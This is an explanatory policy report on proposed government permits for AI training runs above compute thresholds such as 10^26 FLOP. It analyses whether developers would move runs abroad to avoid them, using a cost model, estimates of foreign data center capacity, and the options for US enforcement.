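# National permits for large AI training runs and the option of training abroad

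## What a training permit is and what training abroad would change

A training permit is government approval that an AI developer must obtain before it starts a training run above a set size. New aircraft designs and medicines already need a regulator's approval before they reach the public, but a training permit would be required earlier, before the product exists. A developer might avoid the requirement by training in another country, since the computers can be anywhere with enough chips and electricity, and the finished model is a file that the company can copy across a border. Any country that acted alone would face this problem, but it matters most for the United States, because most leading developers and the designers of most advanced chips fall under its law.

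### Training runs, FLOP and the compute threshold

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer feeds data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Each request to the trained model takes far less computation and can run on different machines elsewhere, so a company can train a model in one country and serve customers in another.

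The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it performs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for the run.

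A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a legal duty applies. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26. Heim and Koessler calculate that 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 53,000 A100s running at full rated speed for ten weeks, though real runs fall short of that speed. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but a run of this size is still a large industrial project. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators largely because few organizations can reach them, developers can estimate a run's total before starting, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it.

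The amount of computation used in training is still a crude measure of a model's danger. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer study, and basing most decisions about safeguards on that study. A permit system can follow this advice if it uses the threshold only to decide who must apply.

There is also no agreed way to count the computation used in training. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long main stage, while the EU's AI Act also includes later refinement and the generation of artificial training data. Some developers could also escape a fixed threshold by waiting for better algorithms, without moving training abroad. The law journal article cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's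 10^26 run with a quarter of the computation in eighteen months.

### From application to approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for a permit. The plan draws on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, and it would place a new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, within the Department of Energy.

The process opens with a compute report. While planning a new model, the developer tells the regulator how much computation it intends to use. Below 10^26 FLOP it can normally go ahead, although the regulator may call in a slightly smaller run or an unusual design. Above that figure the developer files a Training Authorization Application with five parts:

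- the model's design, its training data and the way the developer plans to release it
- a timetable, with the FLOP planned for training
- predictions of how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions
- safety measures during training, including frequent tests
- the security of the data centers, since a thief could take the model as soon as training has produced it

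A board of officials and independent experts reviews the application and can demand information and inspect sites. It examines the capability predictions most closely, and a developer who cannot justify them will probably not get approval. If the board is satisfied, the regulator issues an authorization that fixes the design, timetable and total compute, and lists the data centers where the run may take place.

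During the run, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint and compares the results with its predictions. If the results fall outside the agreed range, the developer must revise its forecast, and the regulator may require tighter security. In extreme cases the board can halt the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training, with large gains still to come. The regulator decides separately, after further tests, whether the developer may deploy the model, so a training permit does not guarantee permission to deploy.

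The plan discusses thirteen challenges to such a system, and training abroad is not among them. The nearest is "unsanctioned development", in which a developer trains a large model while understating its size to the regulator. *Certified Safe* rates this problem as shallow, partly because few data centers can host such a run and the spending is hard to hide. It also relies on a requirement that owners of very large computing clusters report the clusters' location and capacity to the US government, but the executive order that imposed this requirement is no longer in force. More importantly, the argument concerns developers who conceal a run, and a developer who trains openly under another country's law has no need to conceal it.

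### Reporting duties and approval before release

Most existing rules with a compute threshold require reports and tests but let the developer decide whether to train. US Executive Order 14110 was one such rule. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Heim and Koessler describe it, a company planning or carrying out a run above 10^26 operations had to notify the government and explain how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters). It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. It did not have to wait for the government's consent. The EU's AI Act requires notification, testing and risk reduction above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

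A permit requirement gives developers a stronger reason to move abroad than a reporting requirement does. Reporting takes staff time and some disclosure, whereas a permit application can take months and a refusal blocks the run. If companies did not move because of the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, that is weak evidence that they would stay under a permit requirement.

Approval before release applies after training. The developer can train any model it likes, and the government decides whether the public may have it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models. A company can't avoid such a rule by moving its computers abroad if it still wants American customers. But some harms can occur before any release, and *Certified Safe* gives two examples: the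 theft of a finished model and its secret use inside the company that made it. These harms are the main reasons to want a check before training as well, and a country gives up that protection against them when a run moves beyond its reach.

### What the law attaches to

A permit law has to specify what makes a developer subject to it. The most obvious criterion is the host country, meaning the country where the computers are. A permit based on location covers every run inside the country, whoever owns the company, and officials can enter the building, examine the records and order the machines shut down. It does not cover runs hosted in other countries. A developer might also split a run, staying just under the threshold at home and finishing abroad. *Certified Safe* considers a similar split between two cloud orders, and proposes identity checks on cloud customers and licenses for runs near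 the threshold.

The law can instead apply according to where a developer or its ultimate parent company is based. Under this headquarters test, an American company would need American approval to train in Norway. Such a law is extraterritorial, meaning that it governs conduct outside the country's territory. The regulator can still punish the company through its managers, staff and assets at home, but inspection is harder because US officials cannot simply walk into a Norwegian data center. The site checks and the forced pause in *Certified Safe* would depend on cooperation from the company, the owner of the computers or the host country.

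Finally, whether the law applies can depend on where the developer offers the model. A market-access rule covers anyone who offers a model in the country, wherever it was trained, and could require proof that the regulator approved the training run in advance. The rule's influence depends on how much the developer wants customers in that country. A company that relies on American subscriptions would find a US rule hard to ignore, while a laboratory whose only client is a foreign government could disregard it.

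A law can combine these facts, and it can also place duties on suppliers. For example, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) provided for rules that would require foreign resellers of US cloud services to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Verifying identity is very different from requiring a permit, but the order shows how a duty can apply to an American service sold in another country.

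### Four kinds of training abroad

The debate often treats "training abroad" as one thing. It covers at least four situations, and a permit works differently in each.

A domestic company may rent computers abroad, which moves the training run but not the company's staff, managers or customers. Who owns the computers then matters a great deal, because an American cloud company is still subject to American law when its data center is in another country.

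A domestic company may also build its own data center abroad. This takes far more money and time, so a company is less likely to do it because of a permit alone. But once the site exists, the company can use it for many training runs, and no outside cloud provider checks its identity or reports what it does.

The whole company may also move abroad, including its headquarters and the people who run it. This is the only one of the four options that lets an existing developer avoid a headquarters test. The move has to be more than a change of address on paper, which achieves little if the ultimate parent company is still in the home country.

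The remaining case is a new company that starts abroad and never enters the country. This loss is easy to miss because no company leaves, and it is hard to attribute to the permit. For example, a founder in Paris might train in France to avoid American law or because they live there.

| Situation | Permit based on where the computers are | Permit based on where the developer is based | Rule based on where the model is offered |
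|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company rents abroad | Does not apply | Applies | Applies if it sells at home |
| Domestic company builds abroad | Does not apply | Applies | Applies if it sells at home |
| Whole company leaves | Does not apply | Stops applying once the parent has moved | Applies if it still sells in its former home |
| Newcomer starts and stays abroad | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply while it stays out of the market |

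Training-location arbitrage means choosing the country in which to train a model so that a permit requirement does not apply. Renting computers abroad is the clearest example, and a permit requirement based only on where the computers are located encourages it. A requirement based on where the company is headquartered would formally cover training on computers the company rents or builds abroad. No version of the law would cover a new company that wants nothing from the country that passed it.

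### No permit is yet in force

As of December 2026, no country appears to require government approval of a training run because the run exceeds a compute threshold. In the United States, which has no such requirement, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that it does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In China, an early draft of an AI law lists training compute among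 the criteria for "critical AI", which would need stronger safety and security measures, according to Heim and Koessler.

A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had model review processes in place. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the result as effectively a permitting process.

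There is no record of developers obeying a training permit or leaving because of one, so the evidence has to come from related rules: export controls that kept developers from buying chips, laws that other industries faced in only one country, and conditions that governments have placed on selling a product. None of these is perfectly comparable to a permit. A developer who cannot buy advanced chips at home has a much stronger reason to train abroad than one who has to apply for a permit, so the export-control cases may be better evidence of how a run can move abroad than of how often a permit would cause that.

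The effect of a permit in one country depends on how much training would move abroad and which developers the permit would still screen. The usual measure of movement is the leakage rate, the share of an activity stopped at home by a rule that reappears in other countries. If a permit stopped ten runs of equal size and four of them took place abroad instead, the leakage rate would be 40 percent. The rate does not count the runs that stayed and went through review, and it does not distinguish between the developers who left. A permit could fail badly even with only one run moving abroad, if that run belonged to the one developer the board would have refused. Several runs by experienced companies that would have passed might also move, while the permit still stopped an unqualified newcomer who lacked the money and contacts to train elsewhere.

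## When moving a training run abroad pays

A developer who needs a permit at home can either apply for it or train somewhere else. Applying costs money and time, and the regulator may refuse. Training elsewhere avoids all of that but brings its own costs, from more expensive chips to lost sales. A company that looks only at money will move the run when

F + cT + pL > R + W + S + E

The left side is the expected cost of applying and the right side is the expected cost of moving.

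| Term | Meaning | What anyone knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fees and staff time for the application | Little until a law sets the requirements |
| T | Days by which the review delays the run | The law can set a maximum |
| c | Cost of each day of delay | Outsiders can price idle chips but not lost business |
| p | Probability of refusal | Unknown, and different for every developer |
| L | Loss if the regulator refuses | Only the developer can estimate it |
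| R | Extra cost of computers abroad, including any wait for them | Rental prices are public, but terms for large clusters mostly are not |
| W | Moving staff, data and software | The developer can estimate it |
| S | Securing the foreign site, plus the remaining risk of theft | The spending is predictable and the risk is not |
| E | Expected penalties and lost sales at home | Depends on the law and its enforcement |

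The developer's loss from being refused a permit, L, may be less than the full value of the run, because the developer can still train abroad. L is the value of the run or the cost of moving it, whichever is less.

Only differences between home and abroad, such as in security, count on the right side. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out AI chips, quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's warning that the newer, specialized ones "have limited cybersecurity". A developer who would have rented from such a company at home loses little security by renting from a similar one abroad, but a developer with its own guarded data center loses more.

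A developer also has to accept a host country's drawbacks along with its advantages, because it can't combine one country's permit rules with another's power grid and courts for the same data center. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, an essay on how technology companies exploit differences between laws, argues that this bundling of laws and resources restrains these companies.

### Why training can happen far from users

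Someone using a chatbot waits for every reply. A signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross an ocean and return, and an application that makes many requests in a row incurs that delay each time. Companies therefore have a reason to serve models from sites near their customers.

A training run can take place far from a developer's customers because none of them are waiting for a response. The developer copies the data to the site once. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 60 terabytes of text would take about 13 hours to send, and a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take under half an hour to send back. Engineers can start, watch and restart the run from another continent. Most of the traffic during the run is between chips in the same cluster, which have to be close to one another because in ordinary training they exchange updates every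 few seconds.

Reinforcement learning loosens even that requirement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it as the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and do other tasks. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Making the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a user. Separate chips can make them, even in another country, if they receive updated copies of the model often enough.

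A developer could spread reinforcement learning over several smaller sites, or pre-train at home and do the reinforcement learning abroad. Whether this affects the need for a permit depends on which compute the law counts. If the threshold covers only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, a developer needs no permit for additional reinforcement learning and has no reason to move it.

### The cost of 10^26 FLOP

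The computation in a training run equals the number of chips, times their peak speed, times utilization (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice), times the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, it performs about 396 trillion per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes roughly 32,500 H100s, or about 70 million chip-hours.

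The developer needs about 43,000 chips at 30 percent utilization and about 26,000 at 50 percent. Using half as many chips would double the run to 180 days. That might suit a smaller foreign site, but during a long run competitors can overtake the developer with better algorithms and newer chips.

The rental price depends on the type of deal:

- SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by an industry research firm, put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026. At that price the run costs about $165 million.
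- EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. The two prices put the run at about $190 million and $250 million.
- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $2.95 for November 28, which makes the cost about $207 million.

The calculations below use $2.95. None of these prices is a quote for 32,500 connected chips, and a developer may have to rent them for much longer than 90 days. According to SemiAnalysis, most rentals by value run for at least six months, and AI companies usually get clusters of this size on contracts of four or five years. Such a contract is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to go abroad for a single run, though not much of a burden for one that has further work for the chips.

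A run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first model trained with more compute than that was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and if the trend continued there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's later model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a run of that size would take about 160,000 H100s for 90 days and cost about $1 billion.

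Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some leading developers could therefore avoid the permit by keeping their runs slightly smaller, which is cheaper than moving them abroad.

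### A 30-day review, a one-year review and a refusal

To compare applying with moving, suppose a developer plans the 10^26 run and has already rented chips at home. Apart from the rental price, every figure here is an assumption:

- The application costs $5 million, and the chance of refusal is 5 percent.
- Each day of delay costs $1 million in postponed earnings. If the chips stand idle in the meantime, the rent adds $2.3 million a day.
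- The run is worth $500 million to the developer, over and above its cost.
- Chips abroad cost 20 percent more, or about $40 million, and become available 60 days later, which costs another $60 million in postponed earnings.
- Moving staff, data and software costs $20 million, and securing the new site costs $40 million.
- The permit law covers only runs inside the country, so there are no penalties or lost sales.

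Moving the run abroad then costs $160 million. A refusal would cost the same, because the developer would move the run rather than give up $500 million. A 5 percent chance of refusal therefore adds $8 million to the expected cost of applying.

| Choice | Cost if the chips do other work during the review | Cost if the chips stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| Apply, 30-day review | $43 million | $112 million |
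| Apply, one-year review | $378 million | About $1.2 billion |
| Move abroad | $160 million | $160 million |

The developer stays if the review takes 30 days and moves the run abroad if it takes a year, whether its chips sit idle or are used for other work in the meantime. The break-even review length is about 45 days with idle chips and about 147 days with chips in use. The figure for a full year of idle chips is unrealistically high, since any sensible company would find another use for its chips or rent them out.

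After a refusal, the developer can no longer avoid the costs of the application and the delay, so a faster review would not affect whether it moves. It can spend $160 million on moving or lose a run worth $500 million, so it will move unless it expects penalties and lost sales of more than $340 million.

The cost of delay could be far higher for a leading company. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, an increase of about $44 million a day. If a delayed model would have brought in a quarter of that, each day of delay would postpone $11 million in revenue, and a 30-day review would cost over $300 million. That is more than the $160 million cost of moving in the example, but the 60-day wait for foreign chips would cost another $660 million. For such a company, the choice depends mostly on whether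 the review or the wait abroad is shorter.

At present the wait for computing capacity abroad may well be longer than the wait for a permit at home. SemiAnalysis found in March that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and that even 64 H100s were hard to find. In September Nanos and colleagues wrote that supply had "gone to zero". Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a developer with enough money could outbid other customers for some of the rest. But most of the chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone there and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. A company that already controls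 a large foreign cluster has no wait, so even a 30-day review could be a good reason for it to move a run.

### How the government might respond

So far the example has treated penalties and lost sales as fixed at zero. In practice they depend on what the government does after a developer leaves, which the developer has to guess. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game with three main steps in their journal article *AI regulation* (2025). First, the government decides whether to regulate. Each company then complies or evades. If companies evade, the government either tolerates it or strengthens enforcement, for example by extending the law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too costly can still withdraw from the market.

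A developer can evade a training permit requirement by training in another country. Suppose also that extended enforcement would cost the developer $1 billion in penalties and lost sales. If the chips do other work during the review, a one-year review costs $378 million and moving costs $160 million, which is $218 million less. The developer will therefore move if it thinks the chance of such enforcement is below about 22 percent. Large penalties do little if developers doubt that the government will impose them.

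The EU's AI Act has from the start covered providers outside the EU if their systems' output is intended for use there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the Act, notes that one of the stated reasons is to prevent circumvention. A developer who expects such a provision has to consider losing that market before deciding where to train.

Ireland's enforcement of European privacy law is the closest parallel to training abroad among the historical cases that Lancieri and colleagues mention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company's lead regulator is usually the one in the country of its main European office, and several large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland. Lancieri and colleagues argue that technology companies captured the Irish regulator and so prevented enforcement. In the game's terms, the EU regulated, the companies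 benefited from a lenient location, and the evasion went largely unpunished. The companies kept their European customers, just as a developer who trains abroad would keep its customers at home under a permit law based only on the location of the computers.

In another case, leaving hurt the company much more. Google withdrew from China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and lost Chinese users as a result. The Chinese government kept its rule, and its citizens lost access to the product. A training permit would force developers to choose between complying and losing the market only if the country also made approval a condition of selling there.

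### Does any permit drive training away?

AI companies have an interest in predicting that moving a training run abroad will pay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warnings that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development toward countries with little oversight, and that even modest requirements could harm national security. The paper disputes the belief that safety oversight slows developers too much. Similar predictions are common in internet policy. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes testimony that no agency could discipline website operators who move their servers offshore, and a warning by Konstantinos Komaitis that British rules would drive platforms to host abroad. A forecast by someone who opposes a rule is weak evidence of its effects.

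Proponents of regulation also take the risk seriously. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, but warns that developers may move workloads to countries with lower standards. It leaves open how best to persuade them to stay.

In the worked example, a developer with a good chance of approval would rather wait through a 30-day review than pay to move, so not every permit drives training away. The preference is stronger if the review doesn't delay the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies spend heavily on experiments before they commit to a long run. If the developer can apply during those experiments, a 30-day review may cause no delay, and the cost of applying falls to about $13 million.

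A predictable permit decision matters as much as a fast one. A developer who knows that the decision will come within 30 days can rent chips from day 31. If it might take 30 to 120 days, the developer must either reserve chips that may sit idle or give them up and spend months finding replacements. Ninety idle days would cost $207 million in rent, as much as the training run.

Developers are also more likely to leave if they plan more runs. In the example, the wait for chips, the transfer and the security work are one-time expenses totaling $120 million, and each run abroad costs only $40 million extra. If every review at home leaves the chips idle for 30 days, two runs cost about $220 million extra at home and $200 million extra abroad, so the company moves. If the chips have other work during the reviews, each run costs about $40 million extra in either place, and the company never recovers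 the initial expense of moving.

A slow review may also lead some developers to wait for better algorithms instead of applying for a permit or training abroad. At the rate of improvement in the previous section, a one-year wait would reduce the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 2 × 10^26 FLOP after the same wait, still above the threshold.

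A short and predictable review mainly keeps at home the developers who expect to pass. A developer that puts its chance of refusal at 90 percent would move without applying. Moving at once costs $160 million. Applying first has an expected cost of $179 million, even if the review takes 30 days and the chips have other work in the meantime, because the developer will probably have to pay for the move anyway. If the review took less than 11 days, applying first would be slightly cheaper, but the developer would still probably be refused and train abroad. To keep the run at home, the government would have to make moving more expensive, through penalties, lost sales or limits on the supply of chips.

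## Where large training clusters exist outside the United States

A developer that wants to avoid a permit by training abroad needs tens of thousands of chips in one place and an owner willing to rent them. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. The rest are spread across many countries, so the total number of chips abroad is a poor measure of how many training runs could take place there.

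### Capacity by country

Epoch AI has estimated each country's share of AI computing capacity in two ways. The older method adds up known clusters, meaning groups of connected chips. By this method, Epoch AI put the United States at about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China at 15 percent. The method misses unreported clusters, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many owners rent their chips to customers elsewhere.

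The newer method tracks chips through customs records, since factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and most of them appear in export records. It yields an estimate that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

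Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, so some of the capacity that appears to be in Malaysia may be in China.

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the roughly 60 largest sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI capacity. That implies a world total of about 44 million. If 18 percent of that total is outside the United States and China, other countries have roughly 8 million, enough for more than 200 simultaneous runs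 of 10^26 FLOP. But most of those chips are not in large clusters, and nearly all are already in use.

### Foreign sites that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days

A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization. At least six sites outside the United States appear to have that many H100-equivalents. The estimates come from Epoch AI, which studies satellite images, permits and company statements. It infers a site's power partly from its cooling equipment, according to its *Methodology*. Globaia (2026) republishes the figures for several of the smaller sites.

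| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Owner or operator | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 584,000 | 5 | DayOne; chip owner unknown | Unknown |
| DayOne Kempas, Malaysia | 422 MW | About 500,000 if its chips are like Nusajaya's | About 6 | DayOne; chip owner unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Up to 286 MW | About 100,000 | About 30 | Huawei | Probably many customers |
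| CoreWeave Norway | 42 MW | 51,000 | 58 | CoreWeave | Possibly OpenAI |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, China | 118 MW | 48,000 | 61 | Envision | Unknown |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | 46,000 | 63 | Firmus | Unknown |

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling. The Kempas power figure is from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, and the Ulanqab figures are from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The Horinger figure is derived from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which puts the site's capacity at roughly 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

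All six sites could still finish within 90 days at 30 percent utilization, which would require about 43,000 H100s. A seventh site, Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei in China, would just miss that limit, taking 92 days at 40 percent utilization. It has 213,000 H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s. Only the two Malaysian sites have the roughly 160,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, in 90 days.

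The true number of capable sites could be higher than six, because Epoch AI covers only large sites that it can identify, and most of the world's chips are elsewhere. It could also be lower, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, so a site may have enough chips but be unable to use them all for one run. Training spread over many sites could weaken any policy that relies on large sites.

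Few of the six clusters are likely to be open to an American developer who wants to avoid a permit. Two are in China, and CoreWeave, an American company, runs the Norwegian one. That leaves Melbourne and the two Malaysian sites, all of which may be full.

A 10^26 FLOP run also doesn't require a huge site. At the ratio of chips to power in CoreWeave's Norwegian data center, 32,500 H100-equivalents need about 27 megawatts, while the largest American site draws 1,246. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, fairly ordinary data centers in many countries will therefore soon be able to reach it.

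### Operating and announced capacity

Malaysia has the most operating capacity of the countries considered here. Its two largest sites are in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. Singapore has little land and imports water and power. Fortune (2025) links Johor's data center boom partly to this scarcity and to the limits Singapore placed on new data centers in 2019. Developers responded to those limits by building just over the border, but they needed sites for data centers and were not trying to avoid a rule about training.

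According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, builders began clearing the land in June 2023, and the first 50 megawatts were running by the end of 2024. By January 2026 the site had 240 megawatts and computing power equal to 282,000 Nvidia H100s, from a mix of H100 and B300 chips. It now has 473 megawatts if four buildings that looked nearly finished in April opened on schedule by October. DayOne, the operator, split off from the data center company GDS in 2025, according to Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya*. Nobody has publicly identified the owner of the chips. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is among the companies with a cluster in Malaysia.

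Developers in the Gulf have announced far more data center capacity than they have finished. Companies backed by the Emirati state are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a target of 5 gigawatts. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on December 8 that the first two buildings, designed for 200 megawatts, are complete. With current chips they could hold well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, but their completion does not mean that a cluster is running there yet. Saudi Arabia's Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion. The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية (2026), in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, reported in September that both countries were pressing ahead despite the war between the United States and Iran, and that the projects depend on foreign partners, including OpenAI.

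The Nordic countries have smaller sites, but some are already running. CoreWeave's Norwegian data center opened in July 2025 with about 20,000 Nvidia B200s. Farther north, the infrastructure company Nscale operates 30 megawatts at Glomfjord and could expand the site to 60, according to Nscale's *AI Infrastructure*. Whether Glomfjord could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days depends on how new its chips are. Stargate Norway, which OpenAI announced in July 2025, is a much larger project. The plan was for 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker each owning half, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway*. If the chips are B200s, they would match the computing power of about 250,000 H100s.

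For Europe as a whole, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with France in the lead. The 2031 figure assumes that companies and governments build most of what they have announced. According to the think tank interface, the EU's own program consists of 19 "AI factories", which will have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and planned "gigafactories", which would have at least 100,000 each. Even the largest AI factory would take about 117 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, while a gigafactory could finish in about a month. The original plan was for five gigafactories, but in November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The gigafactories are meant for training leading models, but public money covers about a third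 of the construction cost under the original plan, so governments could have a say in who uses them.

India is more important as a future host than a present one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks countries using a financial model of data center projects and places India fifth. If projects there came online a year sooner, India would rise to second, behind only the United Arab Emirates.

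### American influence over foreign sites

A government usually has the most power over computers in its own territory, but it can also have influence through the companies involved. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts these connections separately. For example, companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

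Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of that capacity is abroad, but the companies that control it must still obey American law.

| Strongest American connection | Sites | What the US government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | CoreWeave Norway | Give orders to the operator under US law |
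| Tenant or partner | Abu Dhabi campus; Stargate Norway, as announced | Restrict the American company, but not the foreign owner |
| Chips | DayOne Nusajaya; Southgate Melbourne | Attach conditions to chip licenses and hold back later shipments |
| Little or none | Huawei Horinger | Very little |

Influence through an operator is most useful for enforcing a permit, because the operator can see which customer is using a large cluster and cut that customer off. Influence through a tenant works only while the tenant is American. If OpenAI gave up its place in a foreign data center, for example, the owner could rent it to someone else.

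Supplying the chips gives the American government less influence. Once installed, they keep working even if the government objects to the site's next customer. The owner may still comply so that it can buy the next generation of chips, especially if it plans to expand the site. Alibaba's Zhangbei site shows the limits of this influence, since it runs on Nvidia chips that a Chinese company owns and keeps in China.

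The US government could also gain some influence through financing if American banks or investors put conditions on their money, though this influence is likely to be weakest where a foreign government pays. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed government investment in AI. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is seeking foreign investors, which may give outsiders more influence. But investors usually want a return and have little reason to care which country's permit a customer would otherwise have sought.

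Until a law uses this influence, it has no effect on whether developers train abroad to avoid regulation. A permit requirement that covers only computers in the United States does not use it.

### How quickly new sites could open

CoreWeave's Norwegian site took about 18 months from the start of construction to operation, and the first buildings at Nusajaya took about as long. In the previous section's example, each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, so waiting 18 months for a new data center would cost almost $550 million, more than the $500 million the run is worth. A developer who wants to avoid a permit for one run therefore has to find a site that already exists or is nearly finished.

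Host countries also compete mainly on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. Doubling the price of its electricity would cost less, because most of the money goes into computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Lokshin's *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), written for the World Bank, similarly finds that the cost of producing computation differs by only 12 to 20 percent across 85 countries. Doubts about regulation, financing or trust can easily cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A country can't attract many training runs just by having no permit requirement and low electricity prices.

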